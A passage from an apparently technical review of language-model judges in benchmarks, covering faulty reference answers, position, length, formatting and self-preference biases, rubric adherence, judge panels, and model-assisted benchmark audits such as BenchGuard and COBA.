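GPT-5 simplified this to n(n + 1)/3, rounded up. Both formulas give 7 when n is 4, and the mathematicians confirmed that they are always equal. GPT-5 mini accepted the simplified form, while Omni-Judge rejected it because it looked different.

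Nine of GPT-5 mini's 12 errors came instead from faults in the dataset. One problem asks for all pairs of positive integers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists four pairs, (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3), but there are infinitely many. One missing pair is (9, 2), for which mn − 1 is 17 and m² + n² is 85, or 5 × 17. GPT-5 gave the complete answer, and GPT-5 mini marked it wrong because it included pairs that were not in the reference. Of the 100 disagreements, 11 involved a wrong or incomplete reference and three involved an unclear problem.

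The paper's results support a narrower conclusion than its title, which suggests that benchmarks stop working when models become smarter than their judges. GPT-5 mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, made few mistakes of its own as a judge in the sample, because comparing an answer with a sound reference is easier than finding the answer. Once a judge can make that comparison reliably, faults in the references account for a larger share of the remaining errors.

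On the tagged problems, even the better judge did badly, because matching a reference was the wrong test. One problem asks for an estimate and states a scoring formula under which GPT-5's answer would have earned 18.44 points. Omni-Judge marked the answer wrong because it was not the exact value, and both judges rejected many other good estimates for the same reason. On 28 problems with a missing image, GPT-5 correctly said it lacked enough information. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 responses wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

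### What judges do with a wrong reference

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, deliberately gave wrong references to 13 judges. They took factual questions with short answers and replaced each reference with a false one. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as another person's name. Others were plausible mistakes, such as saying that Iceland is made up of glaciers instead of volcanoes. Each judge then graded one response that gave the true answer and one that repeated the false reference. These are the results for four of the judges on SciQ, a set of science questions:

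| Judge | Failed the true answer, random reference | Failed the true answer, plausible reference | Passed the false answer, random reference | Passed the false answer, plausible reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.8% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 93.7% | 14.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.1% | 63.5% | 30.3% | 94.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 23.1% | 40.8% | 47.1% | 97.3% |

Lee and colleagues count all of these verdicts as correct because they define the judge's job as applying the reference. For someone who wants true answers to pass, every percentage in the table is an error rate. GPT-5 scored best by their standard, so it would misgrade the most answers in a benchmark with wrong references. GPT-4o often marked both answers wrong, the true one because it contradicted the reference and the false one because it was false.

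They conclude that judges need to follow references more closely. That is right when the benchmark's reference is more up to date than the judge, or when a task deliberately uses made-up facts. But following references more closely would make grading worse on problems like the one about pairs of integers, where the judge needed to notice that the reference was incomplete.

Changing the prompt did not solve the problem. By Lee and colleagues' standard, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ was 48.7 points lower with random references than with the original ones. Telling it to rely only on the reference reduced the gap to 34.1 points, while asking it to reason step by step increased it to 66.2. In one case, the false reference answer for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book* was Bing Russell. The judge reasoned that the answer should be Shere Khan and marked a response that matched the reference wrong.

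Ma and colleagues found that even text that only loosely supports an answer can mislead a judge. They paired each of 59 wrong values with snippets from the agent's history where it happened to appear. Three of the four judges then each accepted between 28 and 49 of the wrong values, while the largest, Qwen3.8-27B, accepted only two.

### Rubrics written from one solution

A rubric can cause the same problem as a single reference, and it can also penalise one choice several times. In the gene example, a rubric written from the author's program might give one point for including sex, one for the resulting number of genes and one for naming the most significant gene. An analysis that left out sex could lose all three points for one defensible decision. The risk of undervaluing a random forest in ScienceAgentBench is a milder version of this problem.

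Some tasks require detailed matching. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) builds rubrics from court judgments. When a court partly upheld a claim for money, the system's answer must match the exact amount, the date from which interest runs and the method of payment. This is fair if the system's task is to predict what that court decided. If the task were to say what the law supports, the rubric would reject a sound argument for a different amount, even one that another judge might reasonably have awarded. The rubric does allow some variation, since it ignores litigation costs when checking the final order.

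Wang and colleagues found that grading faults were the most common kind of problem in two groups of benchmarks, making up 51% of the problems they found in AI safety and 57% in information retrieval. They attribute this to answers with many parts, which often need judges and rubrics. These figures cover every kind of grading fault, so they do not show how common anchoring is.

### When the judge is already flexible

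A judge with one reference answer can still recognise other ways of writing that answer. The judge for the BixBench question about treeness, for example, already accepted both decimals and percentages when experts added the rule asking for a decimal.

The experts' rule may even have created a small mismatch. If the reference were 0.05, an answer of 5% would now break the instructions, but the judge would presumably still accept it unless someone had also changed its prompt. The rule does help by discouraging a bare "5", which would be ambiguous.

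Two judges also handled differences of form well in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026). They relabelled 1,770 outcomes that a strict text-matching script had already labelled, and agreed with the script on about 96%, with kappas of 0.93 and 0.94. Most disagreements were over responses the script could not parse, for example because the answer line was in bold. In most of the remaining cases, the judges accepted the reference answer in a different form or with extra words, though a few of these were paraphrases that a strict reader might reject.

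Some judges err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting correct ones. In *SLMJury* (2026), false acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best small judges. These judges also wrongly rejected some correct competition-maths solutions that used uncommon notation or derivations, a pattern that resembles anchoring.

Grading a reworded answer is a much easier test for a judge than grading a different answer reached by another valid method. The judge can compare a reworded answer with the reference, but it can't tell from the reference whether 1,240 genes is an acceptable alternative to 1,310.

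### Ways to accept more than one answer

The best evidence supports criteria that describe what a good result must do. *Re²Math* (2026) asks systems to find theorems that research papers need, and its judge checks whether a theorem is sufficient, even if it comes from a source the paper did not cite. In an audit of 175 outputs, the judge had passed 45, of which 42 used a different source. A human annotator upheld 39 of those and all three that used the cited source, for a total of 42 valid answers. A judge tied to the cited source would have rejected 39 of these valid answers. The audit had only one annotator and did not use a simple random sample, so the proportion may differ across the whole benchmark.

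Listing several reference answers is a simpler option when there are few alternatives. The gene question could list both 1,310 and 1,240, much as CORE-Bench's team added a second accepted answer to one of its questions. But the list grows quickly if an analysis involves several choices. Five independent yes-or-no decisions can produce 32 different answers, and a longer list makes a wrong answer more likely to match one of them. None of the studies above compares using one reference with using several.

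They do not test judges that can run code either. Such a judge could rerun the submitted analysis and confirm that it produces 1,240 genes, but it would still need a criterion for deciding whether leaving out sex was acceptable. Ma and colleagues' results are a reason for caution about giving judges more information. Showing three judges the agent's full history helped greatly when the source of a value had been cut off. It did not help with values that appeared nowhere in the history, and two of the judges became worse at telling correct from incorrect.

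Code would be most useful together with criteria about the result. The gene rubric could require a suitable statistical model, a correction for testing thousands of genes at once, and a count that matches the program's output. The judge could run the program to check the count and read it to assess the rest.

A measure that takes less work is to use two judges and have a person review their disagreements. In the Omni-MATH sample, this found 14 faulty problems or references in 100 cases. Ballon and colleagues also recommend allowing verdicts other than right and wrong. One could be "differs from the reference but may be correct", which would have suited the problem about pairs of integers. GPT-5 mini could have checked that 17 divides 85, but its instructions didn't let it report that the reference was incomplete.

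## Language-model judges swayed by position, length and authorship

A language-model judge can show preference bias even without a reference answer, by applying a criterion that isn't in the specification, such as which answer came first. Length and authorship can affect verdicts in the same way, but length should count when the specification calls for a short or thorough answer.

To measure such a bias, a researcher changes the irrelevant feature, keeps everything else the same, and records how the verdicts move. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five judges this way: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3-70B. Each judge read two answers and chose one or declared a tie. The test set had 375 pairs:

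| What differs between the two answers | Pairs | Verdict expected of an unbiased judge |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except the order | 50 | Tie |
| One is a padded version of the other (178 words against 64 on average) | 50 | Tie |
| One is cut to about 40% of its length | 25 | The complete answer |
| One uses markdown formatting and the other plain prose | 100 | Tie |
| Different models wrote them | 150 | Tie, if they are equally good |

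Soumik also compared a plain prompt with eight remedies, including swapping the order, adding a rubric, asking for step-by-step reasoning, and combining all three. The tests ran between April and June 2025, so newer judges may behave differently.

### Position

The simplest measure of position bias is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the order is swapped. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs in both orders. The same answer wins both times in 80 pairs, whichever answer is shown first wins both times in 15, and whichever is shown second wins both times in 5. The winner changes in 20% of pairs, and the judge has a net preference of 10 percentage points for the first position. If the 20 pairs had split 10 and 10, the net preference would be zero, but a fifth of the verdicts would still depend on order.

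Soumik reports a net preference of at most 0.04 on identical answers, where 1 means always choosing the first, and calls position bias negligible. But identical answers are an easy test because a judge can tell they are the same. The results of order-swapping are more informative. This remedy runs the judge in both orders, keeps the verdict if both runs agree, and otherwise records a tie. Soumik tried it on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with human preferences, and 200 from LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal.

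| Judge | MT-Bench ties, one order | MT-Bench ties, both orders | Correct on MT-Bench, one order → both | Correct on LLMBar, one order → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 14% | 66.0% → 66.7% | 83.5% → 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24% | 33% | 58.0% → 58.8% | 74.0% → 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 21% | 65.0% → 66.5% | 73.4% → 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 4% | 17% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 66.5% → 60.0% |
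| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4% | 13% | 63.5% → 68.2% | 80.0% → 78.5% |

The extra ties are pairs where the judge named a winner in one order but not the same one in the other. They make up roughly 8% to 17% of the MT-Bench pairs, depending on the judge. Some of these changes are probably random variation between runs, but position clearly matters more on real answers than one would expect from the figure of 0.04.

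*Reliability without Validity* (2026), which collected 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, found that judges with very consistent verdicts often had severe position bias. A judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time it sees the answers in the same order, so repeated runs in one order cannot reveal the bias.

Swapping the order of the answers seems to help on MT-Bench and hurt on LLMBar, and much of this difference comes from how the benchmarks treat ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while four of the judges called only 3% or 4% ties. The extra ties from swapping therefore brought those judges closer to the human labels. On LLMBar, a tie always counts as an error.

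Soumik advises against swapping the order of answers on data like LLMBar because it discards correct verdicts, but many of those verdicts were correct by luck. If a judge always chooses the first answer on some pairs, and the better answer comes first half the time, the judge gets half of those pairs right. GPT-4o's loss of 11 points is about what we'd expect if order decided 22% of its verdicts. Swapping removes the advantage of position but doesn't help the judge identify the better answer. When order decides the verdict, a benchmark could give each answer half a win or have a person decide.

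### Length and formatting

To test for length bias, researchers pair each answer with a longer version that adds no content. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer version minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. If a judge picks the longer version in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter in 10, and declares 10 ties, the score is 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.4.

By this measure, three of Soumik's judges favoured length, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured brevity:

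| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Reasoning, rubric and order swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

All five judges usually chose the complete answer over the truncated one (88% to 100% of the time with the plain prompt), so they could recognise when extra length was useful. The evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers is weak. Its score of −0.12 means the shorter answer won only six more pairs than the longer one, and the preference reversed when the prompt asked for reasoning.

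The pairs were also flawed because the language model used to write the padded versions made 16 of the 50 shorter than the originals. Soumik kept these pairs and classified the answers by their actual length. A judge that chose the longer answer in these pairs was therefore choosing the original, which may have contained more content.

None of the remedies reduced length bias for every judge. The combined remedy reduced this bias only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it raised agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These were the two largest gains, and both remained statistically significant after correction for testing many combinations. A remedy can therefore make a judge agree with people more often while also making it favor long answers more.

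An alternative is to leave the judge unchanged and adjust its results for length, as Dubois and colleagues proposed in 2024 with length-controlled win rates. Soumik cites this method but did not test it. Any such adjustment has to avoid penalising answers that are longer because they are more complete.

*Reliability without Validity* reports length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges and contrasts this with much larger effects in research from 2023. The studies used different judges and answers, so neither result can replace testing the judge a benchmark uses.

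Formatting had a larger effect than length in Soumik's tests. When both answers had the same content, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude, +0.40 for Llama and +0.10 for GPT-4o. Markdown can make a technical answer easier to read, so Soumik and a volunteer also compared 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two readers, one of them the study's author, cannot show what people in general prefer, but the gap is large. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown to +0.49 for Claude and +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Converting all answers to the same format before judging should remove more of the effect.

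### Why preferring one's own answers may be justified

Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own model's outputs self-preference. The raw preference proves nothing, because those outputs may be better.

Suppose model A writes correct programs for 80 of 100 tasks and model B for 60. If A judges both sets perfectly, it will pass 20 more of its own programs than of B's without any bias. Now suppose A passes every correct program but also some incorrect ones, for a total of 86 of its own and 62 of B's. Six of the passes for its own programs and two of those for B's are then wrong. The two wrong passes for B reflect general leniency, so self-preference accounts for four points of the 24-point gap.

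*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the raw gap can be. Chae, Kim and colleagues gave ten models a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events and characters, and asked each model to choose 20 that would make a good story. Each model did this 30 times, and all ten then scored the 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. Every model chose from the same sentences, so writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection.

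Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. The largest gap was 1.09 points, for Kimi K2.6, but nearly all the other judges also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. The remaining self-preference was 0.003 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06).

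The average effect was near zero, but it varied substantially between judges when the researchers let it differ, so some judges may have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down. The adjustment also uses the judges' scores to define quality, because a story selection has no verifiably correct answer.

### Self-preference with verified answers

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks whose results a script can check. Twelve models wrote answers and then judged whether one another's answers met each criterion, one criterion at a time. Some criteria came from IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as "no commas", and others were unit tests from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

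Their measure starts with the criteria that an answer objectively fails, and asks how often the judge wrongly marks them as met. It then divides the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for unrelated models' answers:

self-preference ratio = wrong passes for own failures (%) / wrong passes for unrelated models' failures (%)

In the example above, A wrongly passes 6 of its own 20 bad programs (30%) and 2 of B's 40 (5%), so the ratio is 6. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

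On IFEval, 11 of the 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but only two were clearly above it after allowing for chance. The results on LiveCodeBench were much stronger. The ratio was 20.2 for GPT-5, 6.0 for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B, and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, at 97% of verdicts correct. Its ratio is so high partly because it seldom passed other models' failures. A ratio of 20 could mean 20% against 1% or 2% against 0.1%, which would affect a benchmark very differently.

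A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often all 12 judges misjudged them and recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and 0 in the easiest. So the difficulty of judging its programs explains some of the effect, but probably not all.

The rest may not be favouritism. A model that overlooks an edge case when writing a program may overlook it again when checking the program. Pombal and colleagues did find a link with recognition. Among nine open models, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for those it did not. But the outputs a model recognises most easily may also contain its most typical mistakes.

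On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against human-written criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict. This figure is less certain than one based on verified answers, because GPT-5's grades were compared with the majority vote of five judges. If GPT-5 was right about some of its answers and the panel was wrong, the method counted the difference as bias.

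### Naming the author and hiding it

Chae and colleagues also tested how telling a judge who produced a selection affects its judgment. They matched selections that a judge had scored similarly without labels, then presented each one twice, once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model", so half of the labels were false.

Selections labeled as the judge's "own" averaged about 4.9 out of 7, and those labeled "other" averaged 4.5, regardless of who had actually made them. All ten judges scored the "own" label higher. Six raised scores for work labeled "own" and lowered them for work labeled "other". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores, GPT-5.5 only lowered them, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores for both labels, but more for "other".

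The effect was smaller and less uniform in a second test on 90 research proposals, which another model had rewritten in a common style. The "own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12.

Benchmarks should leave out the label, since doing so removes this effect and has no downside. The output itself can still contain clues to its author. Even in the story selections, which contained no original writing, a simple classifier identified the author 51% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Rewriting answers in a common style would hide more clues, but it could also correct or introduce mistakes. Hiding authorship by any method doesn't help when a judge passes its own model's faulty program because both miss the same error.

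### Self-preference in image captions

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) found self-preference in models that work with images as well as text. Twelve models each wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 images, and all 12 scored every caption. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, gave its own captions an average of 0.80 out of 1, while GPT-4o gave them 0.69.

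That gap could mean that Gemini scores all captions highly, so Koyama and colleagues first put every judge's scores on a common scale. Then, for each model that wrote captions, they compared each judge's score with the average from all 12 judges. Better captions should get high scores from every judge, so only a judge's departure from the others counts as bias. All 12 models scored their own captions above this average. Some also favoured related models. For example, the older model LLaVA-1.5 preferred captions by other LLaVA models, perhaps because they share components and training data.

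The method shows the direction of the bias better than its size. The strongest self-preference score was 3.02, but scores are measured in standard deviations across the judges, and with 12 judges no score can exceed about 3.3. The same pattern would have produced the same score even if the judges had differed by only a thousandth of a point.

The study provides little evidence about position or length, since judges scored short captions one at a time. Judges of images have their own faults. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee, Park and Im (2026) found that many barely lowered their scores when a black square replaced the image.

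### Whether judges follow their rubrics

A detailed rubric should leave less room for irrelevant preferences, but only if the judge uses it. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. The researchers checked how well the five scores predicted the verdict, using a regression:

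overall = β₀ + β₁ × correctness + β₂ × completeness + β₃ × safety + β₄ × conciseness + β₅ × style + error

They also tried a version with squares and products of the scores. The variation that neither version explains doesn't follow consistently from the rubric scores. It made up 26% of the total for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 52% to 61% for QwQ-32B and 71% to 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The last two had less unexplained variation when they reasoned before answering.

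Feuer and colleagues describe rankings built on such verdicts as largely noise. This is too strong, because their prompt told judges to consider how much each criterion mattered for the question. A judge following that instruction could give correctness more weight in maths and style more weight in fiction, and a regression with one fixed set of weights would leave some of its verdicts unexplained.

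A low unexplained share doesn't prove that a judge followed the rubric, either. A judge could form a general impression and give every criterion the same score, and the regression would explain its verdict perfectly. Something like this seems to have happened, because the correlations between most criteria were above 0.93. Conciseness was an exception, but it had little influence on the overall verdict.

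Arena-Hard Auto then converts the verdicts into chess-style ratings. A regression on the criteria explains these ratings almost completely. Feuer and colleagues say the conversion hides the underlying uncertainty. Some of the improvement in fit is real, because combining hundreds of verdicts cancels random errors. But it can't cancel a preference that helps the same system on every question, such as a preference for markdown.

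The wording of the prompt also affects judgments. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models as judges of question-answer pairs and found that more detailed prompts reduced leniency by as much as 28.9 percentage points, while accuracy rarely changed. Accuracy alone can miss such a shift because a stricter judge may make fewer false acceptances but more false rejections.

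Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on HealthBench criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy. Criteria that describe a fault, such as "is overly verbose", also increased it. Rubrics still led to less self-preference than asking a judge to choose directly between two answers.

### Judge panels and shared errors

A panel gives the same output to several judges and takes the majority verdict. This should dilute any one model's preference for itself. Pombal and colleagues tried it with five judges from different families, and these were the self-preference ratios on LiveCodeBench:

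| Author of the programs | Judging itself | Judged by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.2 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The panel removed most of GPT-5's advantage, but was still about four times as likely to wrongly pass a failed response by GPT-5 as one by an unrelated model. GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so at least two other judges must have made the same mistake each time. The panel was also unusually good at catching failures by Llama and Gemma. It therefore favoured the strongest model, probably because that model's mistakes are hard for any judge to see. On IFEval, where self-preference was weaker to begin with, none of the five changes was clearly distinguishable from chance.

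Voting works best when judges make different mistakes. Suppose five judges each get 20% of verdicts wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. If instead 10% of outputs fool all five judges and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 11% of the time, and adding more judges of the same kind cannot bring this below 10%.

Real judges share errors. Pombal and colleagues looked at 1,850 items from LiveCodeBench that every model's program had failed. The correct verdict was always "fail", so judges with independent errors would agree on which items to pass only as often as chance predicts. They agreed more often than chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic like kappa for more than two graders) of 0.15. On 60 similar items from IFEval, alpha was 0.31.

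Running one judge several times and taking a vote helps even less, because voting can only reduce random variation, not the consistent biases that every run shares.

It is less clear which judges belong on a panel. Pombal and colleagues' analysis of 2,497 possible panels doesn't support their claim that including accurate judges is the main way to reduce self-preference. They averaged the members' individual self-preference ratios instead of measuring the panel's vote, and panels with more accurate members had higher averages. GPT-5 probably accounts for much of that, since it was the most accurate judge on LiveCodeBench and had the highest ratio.

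Koyama and colleagues report that selecting and weighting the judges on their panel, instead of giving each one vote, reduced favouritism in caption scores while maintaining agreement with people. A simpler precaution is to stop judges from grading outputs from their own model family. Excluding only the judge's own model would not be enough, since GPT-5 was also 12 times as likely to pass failed outputs from gpt-oss-120B, a model in its family, as those from unrelated models.

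Pombal and colleagues also found that dropping criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference. However, the disputed criteria may be the ones that distinguish good answers from merely plausible ones, and this method keeps any criterion on which the judges agree but are all wrong. For criteria like those in LiveCodeBench, a script that runs the program avoids the problem, so a panel of judges is most useful where no script can check the result.

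## Auditing benchmarks with language models

Finding a grading fault by hand requires reading a task's instruction, reference solution and grader side by side. Few benchmark developers could afford to do this on the scale of OpenAI's audits, so several groups have tried using language models instead. In a static audit, the model reads only the benchmark's own files, while in a trace audit it also sees agents' programs, outputs or traces.

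Two measures describe how well an audit works:

precision = findings that are real faults / all findings

recall = real faults found / all real faults

Suppose a benchmark has 60 faults, and an audit reports 40 findings, 30 of them real. The audit's precision is 75% and its recall is 50%. People can estimate precision by checking the findings. Recall is harder to estimate because it requires a full list of the faults, which nobody has for a realistic benchmark. Studies use partial lists instead, so the meaning of their recall figures depends on where those lists came from.

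### How BenchGuard checks a task

BenchGuard, the tool that Tu and colleagues built, puts a task's instruction, reference program, grading script and environment settings into one prompt, and a model audits them in a single call. Ordinary code runs some simple checks alongside. The prompt sets out six phases:

1. Work out from the instruction what output the task requires.
2. Trace the reference program line by line and compare its data, method, metric and output format with the instruction.
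3. Trace the grading script and ask whether it checks what the instruction requests, accepts every valid format and uses suitable tolerances.
4. Look for gaps and contradictions in the instruction, ignoring details that a system could discover by opening the data.
5. Look for missing packages, wrong file paths and insufficient resources.
6. Remove duplicates, separate findings that combine several faults, and write the report.

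Task 29 of ScienceAgentBench instructs the system to use `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but its reference program reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. An auditor would have to read the instruction and the program together to notice the mismatch.

Phase six uses two tests to decide what counts as one fault. Under the one-fix test, two findings are the same fault if fixing one would make the other disappear. For example, a model might report both that task 12's script looks for drug names and that its instruction asks for SMILES, but changing either the script or the instruction resolves both complaints. Under the split test, the model must report two concerns separately if someone could fix one and leave the other in place. Without these rules, an auditor could raise its number of findings by describing the same fault in several ways.

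The model also gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 1. BenchGuard labels scores of 0.8 and above "confirmed", 0.55 to 0.79 "likely" and 0.3 to 0.54 "possible", and drops anything lower. "Confirmed" is misleading, because it means only that the model thinks a specific line of a file contradicts a specific statement in the specification, not that a person has confirmed the finding. Tu and colleagues warn that the scores are not calibrated, so findings with a score of 0.9 may not be right 90% of the time.

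### Adding an agent's program

BenchGuard can also give the model a program that an agent wrote for the task, along with the program's result and the grader's log. The prompt instructs the model to treat the program as one plausible interpretation of the task and not to assume it is correct. A real attempt can reveal an assumption that is hard to notice in the files. Tu and colleagues give the example of an overly strict tolerance for reordered outputs, but they do not name a task where this happened.

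They tested both modes on 12 faults in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's developers had confirmed. The table shows how many each model identified exactly:

| Auditor | Benchmark files only | With agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 7 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 11 |
| At least one of the five | 11 | 12 |

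Opus 4.6 went from 83.3% to 91.7%, a difference of only one fault. The combined result is more convincing, since the five models made 38 exact identifications without the programs and 46 with them. They also produced more findings on the faulty tasks (194, up from 145), but a larger share of those matched a known fault, so more guessing alone does not explain the gain.

However, the 12 faults are not an independent test of recall, because Tu and colleagues found them through their own auditing and then asked the developers to confirm them. A fault that BenchGuard tends to miss was unlikely to get onto the list. The 83.3% is best read as the share of the project's own discoveries that one model can find again. The developers' confirmation does show that 12 real faults had survived several rounds of human review.

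### BixBench and its experts

BixBench offers a fairer test. Domain experts re-reviewed 50 of its questions and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 issues. The experts did not use BenchGuard, although several of its developers are affiliated with Phylo, the company that published the revised questions.

| Auditor | Issues identified, files only | With summaries of agents' runs | Total findings, files only |
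|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 11 | 16 | 114 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | 8 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 12 | 102 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 10 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 66 |
| At least one of the five | 20 | 21 | 383 |

The best single model found 54.2% of the issues, and the five together found 83.3%, at a total cost of $14.38. But someone then has to read 383 findings, many of them duplicates from different models. Keeping only issues that at least two models identified would reduce the reading but lower the number of issues found from 20 to 15, and requiring three models would lower it to 11. Tu and colleagues say they sorted all the findings that matched no expert issue in under an hour, though they knew the tool well.

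Auditing a benchmark may not require five models. Tu and colleagues gave the same auditing method to coding agents that can explore a benchmark's files themselves. OpenAI's Codex found 20 of the 24 BixBench issues on its own, while Anthropic's Claude Code found 14. On ScienceAgentBench, Claude Code found 10 of the 12 issues and Codex found 7.

Adding information about agents' runs had mixed effects on the BixBench audit. Gemini 3.0 Flash improved from 11 issues to 16, but Opus 4.6 fell from 13 to 8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell by one. Tu and colleagues think the short summaries used here were less informative than the full programs from ScienceAgentBench, which is plausible. But they ran the Gemini models only once, at a setting where outputs vary between runs, so some of the changes may be chance. A summary could also mislead an auditor by making one agent's interpretation look like the natural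 one.

### How well this tests the detection of grading faults

Of the 36 known issues in the two benchmarks, Tu and colleagues put 28 in the instruction category, seven in the reference solution category and one in the evaluation category. All five models found the evaluation issue, in task 12, when they had agents' programs, but a single case cannot establish a detection rate for evaluation issues.

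The categories make grading faults look rarer than they are. In ScienceAgentBench, task 35 doesn't specify an output format, task 67 gives the wrong path for saving the output, and task 26 has a mismatch between a singular and a plural name. Tu and colleagues class all three as instruction faults, but a script that requires an unstated format or name is also checking for something that isn't in the specification. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that models can notice when the instruction and the other files disagree, but much weaker evidence that they can find bad tolerances, unhandled randomness or judges anchored to one answer.

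BixBench's experts revised questions and reference answers, so a fault in a judge's prompt would have appeared on their list only if it also led them to change the question or answer. The five models filed 107 of their 383 findings under evaluation, and the experts' list offers little help in deciding which of those were right.

Tu and colleagues sorted the 272 findings that matched no expert issue and classed 112 as complaints about the evaluator that did not demonstrate any harm to scoring. GPT-5.4 produced 78 of the unmatched findings, including 46 of these complaints. It was also the only model to report judge bias, which it did seven times. Tu and colleagues take this as a sign that models differ in their sensitivity to faults in judges, but GPT-5.4 may simply produce more complaints about graders. It also produced 23 of the 36 findings about incomplete coverage.

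Only 24 of the 272 seemed to be strong possible faults, and they involved just five questions. None of the five is a case of judge bias. Two are clearly grading faults, the removed minus sign and the reversed numeric limits, and the experts' revisions had addressed neither. Models seem able to find grading code that is obviously wrong. To recognise an anchored judge, a model also has to know which other analyses would be valid, and there is very little evidence that it can do this reliably.

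A later audit of ProgramBench, which asks agents to rebuild programs from scratch, produced 114 likely findings in 45 of 200 tasks. Only one was about the validity of a test, so the audit adds little on that subject. The benchmark's maintainers had confirmed some of the findings and were still reviewing the rest.

### Comparing the parts of a tool-using task

BenchGuard excludes open-ended conversations and interactive tasks without a deterministic check. *AgentSuite* introduces COBA, an auditing pipeline for agents that use tools. COBA compares four parts of each task: the user's request, the tools and environment, the expected answer or actions, and the scoring rules.

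Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Denver. The flight-search tool returns one at $180 and one at $210, but the expected action is to book the $210 flight, and the scoring rule accepts only that action. An agent that correctly books the $180 flight will fail, even though the request is clear, the tool works and the scoring rule does what its author intended. An auditor can find the fault only by comparing the expected action with what the tool returns.

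COBA combines rule-based checks with review by a language model. In this example, a rule could compare the two prices, while a model might flag "cheapest" as ambiguous if one fare excludes baggage. Rules give the same result every time and don't depend on a model's judgement, but they catch only the faults that someone anticipated. *AgentSuite* reports that COBA closely matches expert reviewers on widely used benchmarks.

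### Auto Benchmark Audit

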